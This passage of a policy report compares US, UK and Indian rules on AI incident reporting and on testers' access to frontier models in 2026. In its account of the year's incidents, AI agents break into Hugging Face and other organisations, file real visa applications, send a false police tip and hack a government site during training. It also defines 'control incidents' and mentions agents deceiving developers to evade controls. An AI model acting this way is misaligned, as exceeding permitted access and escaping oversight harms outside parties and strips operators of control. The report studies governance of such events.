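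People in Britain and India will still benefit from California's law, because the company has to publish its safety framework and its report on the model. A British official or an Indian professor could compare the report with her own tests and point out what it missed. But if she found that the company had broken its framework, she would have to take her evidence to California's attorney general, because no regulator in her own country could enforce the framework.

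## How did the three governments respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 exposed a weakness in all three governments, which depend on others to tell them when an AI system has done harm. In response, the United States demanded reports from companies, and the United Kingdom began to rewrite a cyber security bill. India already had a six-hour reporting rule, though it was written with human attackers in mind.

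### What happened in 2026

The first event was Anthropic's decision in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Britain's institute published its test results within six days. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued its blueprint on AI-assisted cyber threats in May, and the White House issued its order on frontier models in June.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that they reached Hugging Face's production database. Anthropic then checked its own records and found comparable cases. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches.

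In September, OpenAI described six more incidents and published a framework for reporting such incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). News also emerged that month that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

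Two of Anthropic's cases did little damage but embarrassed the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

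The table shows how long it took people to find out about each incident. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. The dates for the three organisations come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others found out |
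|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| **Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models** | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| **Visa applications** | Between May and August | Unclear | Public in October, after Anthropic told the government |
| **False police tip** | July | Late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |

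Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed anything.

### Washington demands reports

The US government learned of the visa applications from Anthropic. It is less clear when officials first heard about Hugging Face, or from whom.

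Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got involved before the White House did. In early September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC can order companies to hand over documents, so its inquiry is the American one most likely to uncover something a company would rather keep quiet. It has not announced any findings.

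Within days of Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Stan quotes its leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. On 17 October the force's chair, Jay Clayton, said it had also told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, fix their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He added that the force was considering making reports mandatory.

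Clayton also said in a television interview that a company is still to blame when its agent acts alone: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is a sensible principle, but his statement doesn't create legal liability. Courts will have to decide how far existing law supports him, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may give them an early chance.

On 16 October, the day after the force's first formal meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. The practices define a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks the limits or human oversight that its operator had set. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. An event counts even if the agent never affects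 anyone outside the company.

The distinction affects what the developer needs to fix. If a criminal hides instructions in a document and an agent obeys them, the criminal is the main cause, so the event is not a control incident and the developer needs better protection against attackers. The visa applications involved no attacker, so such protection wouldn't have helped.

A near miss is defined separately as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share these with the three agencies too. As Hoefer argues, a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident does not. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

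None of this is compulsory, though it is more precise than anything Washington had before October. The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November, but it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who interfere with American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That description does not seem to cover an AI agent that accesses a government website on its own.

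### Britain's measures of 12 October

The British government knew the problem more directly than most, because agents had acted against real people in July during tests by its own institute. Ministers told Parliament on 7 September that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own. They announced their main response five weeks later.

In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised to extend the use of frontier AI to find flaws in UK government systems. Two pilot programmes had already found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and the AI Security Institute were planning how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than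 the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

Narayan's other promises were more tentative. The government would consider how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against loss of control, including ways to identify and report near misses. It would also "explore" how British hardware expertise could help verify what developers claim about their systems.

In his speech the same day, Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison made his measures sound stronger than they were, because the inspectors enforced legal duties on mill owners, while the measures he had just announced imposed no legal duties on anyone.

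Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, made a similar criticism. She told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, rather than to the companies whose models caused the incidents.

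Polo was right about the package as it stood on 12 October. The search for vulnerabilities produced measurable results, but it protects the government from attack and does nothing to prevent a developer's agents from misbehaving. Her complaint about powers needed updating a week later, when the government tabled an amendment to the Bill, but her complaint about duties still holds.

### A cyber bill that acquired an AI clause

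The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, well before any of these incidents. The bill would update the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules would have to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours instead of the present 72, and would face larger fines for breaking the rules.

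Ministers had begun to widen the Bill before October. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that the government had broadened the test for which cyber incidents a provider must report. Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

The AI amendment followed on 19 October. It is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After a consultation with industry, ministers are to set out the details in secondary legislation, which they make under powers given by an act.

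People disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Jack Miller, who works at the technology company HelmGuard, thought it too weak. He writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, and objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had.

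Both readings could be correct, because a power can be broad once an incident triggers it and useless until then. The secondary legislation will settle much of this. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in charge for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

Miller is more persuasive on near misses. His company began monitoring its own agents and found that its defences had stopped one from fetching secrets from the company's live systems. The attempt caused no incident, so the Bill would let a company in that position decide whether to report it.

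Members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the Bill covers only 12 sectors. The government resisted the single regulator and rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. That is true, but it also counts against the access restrictions that ministers were considering in September. A domestic block can still protect British hospitals from a faulty agent, even if it does not protect anyone abroad.

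### The attack on the benefits system

The incident that moved the prime minister most was probably a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. On 27 November the department announced that some of its online services were down, and it later confirmed the attack. Burnham's view that AI had helped the attackers was an early assessment, not a forensic finding (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, 2026). Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had lost data.

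The attack fitted a trend. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The centre said that the attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary criminals, but were using known weaknesses and had gained no abilities that those criminals lacked.

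Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack, an expert review of its lessons and a rapid check of every department's defences. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

The Bill had not become law by the end of November, and as it stood it would not have applied to the DWP because it did not cover government services. According to 10 Downing Street, ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the Bill should cover those services. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

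### India's six-hour rule

India already had the strictest reporting deadline of the three countries before the 2026 incidents. CERT-In's directions of 28 April 2022 require companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Those who fail to comply can face up to a year in prison or a fine.

The directions cover AI only in part. Their list of reportable incidents includes attacks and suspicious activity affecting systems related to AI and machine learning, so an Indian developer whose model is hacked has to report it. The list also includes unauthorised access to computers, so an Indian company has to report a break-in by an AI agent just as it would one by a person. Some failed attacks count too, because the list includes targeted probing of critical systems.

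Cyber incident reporting rules are harder to apply to accidents without an intruder. If a bank's own agent misreads a request and pays the wrong person, the bank could reasonably conclude that it has no cyber incident to report, because nobody attacked it. A hospital could conclude the same about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. An agent that escapes from a developer's test but is caught before it reaches anyone else's computers would probably not count as a cyber incident either.

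Banks must also report to a second regulator, the Reserve Bank of India, which has long required notice of unusual cyber incidents within two to six hours. In August 2025, its committee on AI recommended that financial regulators create a separate system for AI incidents and be lenient with companies that report in good faith.

In November 2025, the India AI Governance Guidelines proposed a national database of AI incidents. It would collect reports of harm from across the economy, so it could fill the gap left by CERT-In's list. The proposal's current status is unclear. The database would also need staff to check the reports and look for patterns, and the safety institute would be well suited to this work if it were open.

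The 2026 incidents helped persuade Indian officials by October that the country needed regulation, which changed the direction of policy. CERT-In's audit guidelines followed in November. It is uncertain when the Indian government learned of the incidents or who told it.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast?

The table compares the main rules in early December 2026.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Do near misses count? |
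|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal practices** | Developers, voluntarily | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Immediately, according to the Super Intelligence Force | Yes |
| **California's SB 53** | Frontier developers | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Mostly not |
| **UK Bill (not yet law)** | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours for a first notice | No general duty |
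| **India's CERT-In directions** | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing | Some, such as probing of critical systems |

India allows one-sixtieth of the time that California does for reporting an incident, but the two rules apply to different people. The Indian rule relies mainly on victims to report, as will the British one if Parliament passes the Bill in its present form. A victim can describe what happened to its own computers, but not why the agent did it, whether the same model has attacked anyone else or whether the developer has fixed the fault.

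California places the duty on the developer, who can answer those questions, but it defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If an agent deceives its own developer to get round its controls, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false police tip and the 20 visa applications would probably not have qualified. Of the rules in the table, only the voluntary federal practices clearly cover cases like these.

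A short reporting deadline also does little good if nobody is monitoring the agents. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would need to be combined with monitoring of agents while they run. His company may profit from such a requirement, but the incidents support his argument. Nobody knew about the false police tip for more than two months. If India's six-hour rule had applied, Anthropic would have had to report the tip only a few days earlier than it did. A duty to monitor agents during tests would have saved far more time than a stricter deadline.

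Companies also have a good reason to write vague reports, because plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a candid account of what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That report comes from a software company's website and needs confirmation. The Indian committee's advice on banks followed similar reasoning. Leniency makes most sense for near misses, where no victim loses a claim and the government might otherwise not learn of the incident. It is much harder to justify in a case like Hugging Face, where an outside company was actually attacked and discovered the attack before the developer did.

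## How far do the three countries work together and share access to models?

American and British testers have worked together since 2024. But in 2026 the White House showed twice that it can decide when foreigners get access to a new American model. India signs many of the same declarations as the other two countries but is not known to take part in their tests.

### The partnership of 2024

The US and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Their institutes were to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. The next month, the British institute announced it would open an office in San Francisco, partly to strengthen its ties with the American one, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

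The best-known results are the joint reports of late 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which both institutes tested before release. The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with both bodies to strengthen safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. CyberScoop reported that the companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. Testers with direct access to a classifier can look for the harmful requests it misses.

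The two governments assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October the British institute was still working with the US government on the newest models. Joint reports on unreleased American models seem to have stopped, since the last known one covered o1.

The memorandum linked two testing bodies but left open who may receive a model. In 2026, officials outside the partnership took over that decision.

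### How Britain lost access and regained it

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **12 June** | The US Commerce Department cuts off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control directive |
| **Late June and July** | Mythos 5 partly returns, and the controls on Fable 5 end | Negotiations between the department and Anthropic |
| **1 September** | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Company decision, apparently at the White House's request |
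| **24 September** | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers | Informal request; no legal order known |
| **11 October** | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request | No published terms |
| **12 October** | Britain's AI minister confirms that the institute is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Voluntary agreements with developers |

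RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the June directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the legal authority as "infrequently used". It adds that the undisclosed security concern behind the order later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding, and that the two sides negotiated privately for 18 days.

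TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that export specialists doubted the order was lawful, because customers reach these models over the internet and nobody physically exports anything. It also reports an open letter in which more than 80 cyber security leaders said the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws.

The directive did little immediate harm to British testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had received Mythos and Fable before their release. The directive hurt British customers more. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials indicated that any relief would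 probably apply to all countries at once.

The September interruption was less formal and affected the institute directly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British testers, the first time a developer had kept a major model from them before launch, according to the Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, said that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. This wording suggests that the US government already had a say in who received the model, more than three weeks before Politico revealed the request.

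The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American testing centre is not part of that White House office. Politico relied on anonymous sources, but a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

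Some later accounts made the restriction sound broader, such as Infosecurity Magazine, which described it as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. That is probably right for Mythos 5.1. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and the EU's cyber security agency had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5. For other models, the reports name only OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. The two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, but it isn't publicly known whether the British testers saw those models before launch.

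### Why did Washington ask?

A senior American official told Politico that the White House made the request so that it could review new models and secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports the request alongside a series of AI break-ins, including one at an Australian government health portal that Australian officials had disclosed the day before.

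The head start is reasonable in principle. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, each additional copy gives spies another chance to steal it. But the British institute had handled unreleased models for more than two years, and nobody has publicly accused it of leaking one. The official also said that the head start had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release at the start of September. The official's statement could still be true if American officials had finished with Astra first.

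The Financial Times reported that British officials suspected protectionism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), they feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but none of the officials quoted gave that as a reason.

The security and protectionist explanations are hard to separate because the same procedure serves both aims. The June executive order made early government access voluntary. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that by August a programme called Gold Eagle had turned this into something closer to mandatory approval. It argues that if companies need official approval for their lists of partners, the government in effect controls distribution. The administration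 has not published its framework, though groups on both the left and the right have asked for it, so outsiders can't tell whether Britain had to wait for a fixed review or a discretionary decision.

### On what terms did access return?

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, again citing the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies commented when Reuters asked about it.

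Narayan said the next day that the outcome resulted from several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting a loss, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

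He named only one of the models under test, Gemini 4 Argon. Google did not appear in the reports of the September request, so its cooperation doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI have resumed theirs. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers may not clear this up, since Narayan told Parliament in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

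The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption measures the time between two newspaper reports. If the interruption began with the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days.

No published agreement protects Britain from another request, and no one has said whether American officials still get access first. The order allows them up to 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. If British officials had to wait the full 30 days and the company launched the model the following week, they would have a few days for work that can take much longer.

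### What can a guest tester rely on?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote in September that any British AI strategy that depends on the UK's AI testing institute for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. De Zoete defended the testing institute, saying it still tests a range of models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

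De Zoete has a point, because when several companies reach a similar level within months, testing one model gives ministers a fair idea of what the others can do, and they can plan for it. But this doesn't work for safeguards. A weakness in Anthropic's filters may not exist in OpenAI's, so tests of Astra can't replace tests of Mythos 5.1. A developer that avoids British testers also loses some of the best free scrutiny available. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

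Legal powers would help only in part. The EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, but according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

Britain could instead depend less on foreign models. The minister in the Lords cited £1.6 billion for British AI, most of it for hardware, and a group of firms including BAE Systems plans a sovereign frontier model. A white paper from the University of Surrey argues that competing directly with the United States and China is nearly impossible, and looks for cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action. A British model wouldn't solve the testers' problem, because British hospitals and banks will go on using American systems and testers will still need to know how those systems behave.

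Narayan seemed to accept this. He said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain can negotiate for access because its testers offer something in return. India has no comparable body, so in September it had no testing access to lose and nobody negotiating for it.

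### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The network works mostly on how to test models well, and it has no authority to decide whether a model is safe to release.

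India was not a founding member and is not known to have joined since. It often appears on lists of countries with safety institutes, but those lists can include non-members. The one in the New York Times profile of the British institute includes both India and China, which isn't a member either.

The network has run three well-known joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried shared methods on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Singapore then led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber security. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but was not listed as a participant in the other two.

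One of the ten languages was Telugu, spoken mainly in southern India. Foreign governments were therefore testing how safeguards work in an Indian language while India's own institute had no known staff. India could have joined the tests without any developer's permission.

India nominated a member of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did more than 30 other countries and organisations. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse policy, so membership provides information but no access to models.

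### What did the New Delhi summit agree?

India, the United States, the United Kingdom and China were among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed the earlier Bletchley declaration. The American and British endorsements were a diplomatic success for India, which hosted the summit, because both governments had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

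The declaration is voluntary and covers safety under the heading of secure and trusted AI. Its main practical idea for safety is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It is unclear how much of this the participants have built. There are also no known published results from the companies' separate promises on usage data and multilingual testing.

Supporters of the wider agenda have a good case. A government whose citizens have few computers and no chatbot in their own language has little reason to attend a meeting about models that might escape control, but a summit on access gives it one. Better multilingual tests would also make AI safer for people whom English-language safeguards fail to protect. According to the UK Parliament record, a British government witness who had just returned from India told MPs that the central question there had been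 how to pursue adoption and innovation "in sync with" trust, security and safety.

Critics can answer that more governments signed as the commitments on severe risks weakened. At Bletchley, governments named catastrophic harm as a common concern. The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the New Delhi summit.

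The critics are right that the summit left severe risks to others, but it did not stop anyone from working on them. It also met two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Indian ministers were content with voluntary guidelines in February, but by October they were preparing for a law. The summit might have produced a different text if it had been held in December.

### Agreements with India, and the Manchester Compact

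Britain and India have cooperated on AI under their Technology Security Initiative since July 2024. In October 2025 they announced a joint AI centre, whose subjects include responsible AI in health, climate and finance. These subjects fit India's priorities, but nothing public suggests that the two countries will test frontier models together.

The American agreements are mostly about supply. Trump and Modi promised in February 2025 to work on AI infrastructure, and a year later India joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals. Joining doesn't guarantee access to models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier AI.

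Britain has made the most promising offer. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants the G20, the group of leading economies to which all three countries belong, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he is opening the institute's expertise to other countries. He takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami this month, though Politico expects little of substance there, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Private talks would lead up to a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham would need the support of both Washington and Beijing, and Trump has already dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

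India can accept the offer of expertise without waiting for the compact. British staff could train Indian evaluators, who could share their results in Indian languages in return. Britain could not pass on the unreleased American models, because it holds them only with their developers' permission.
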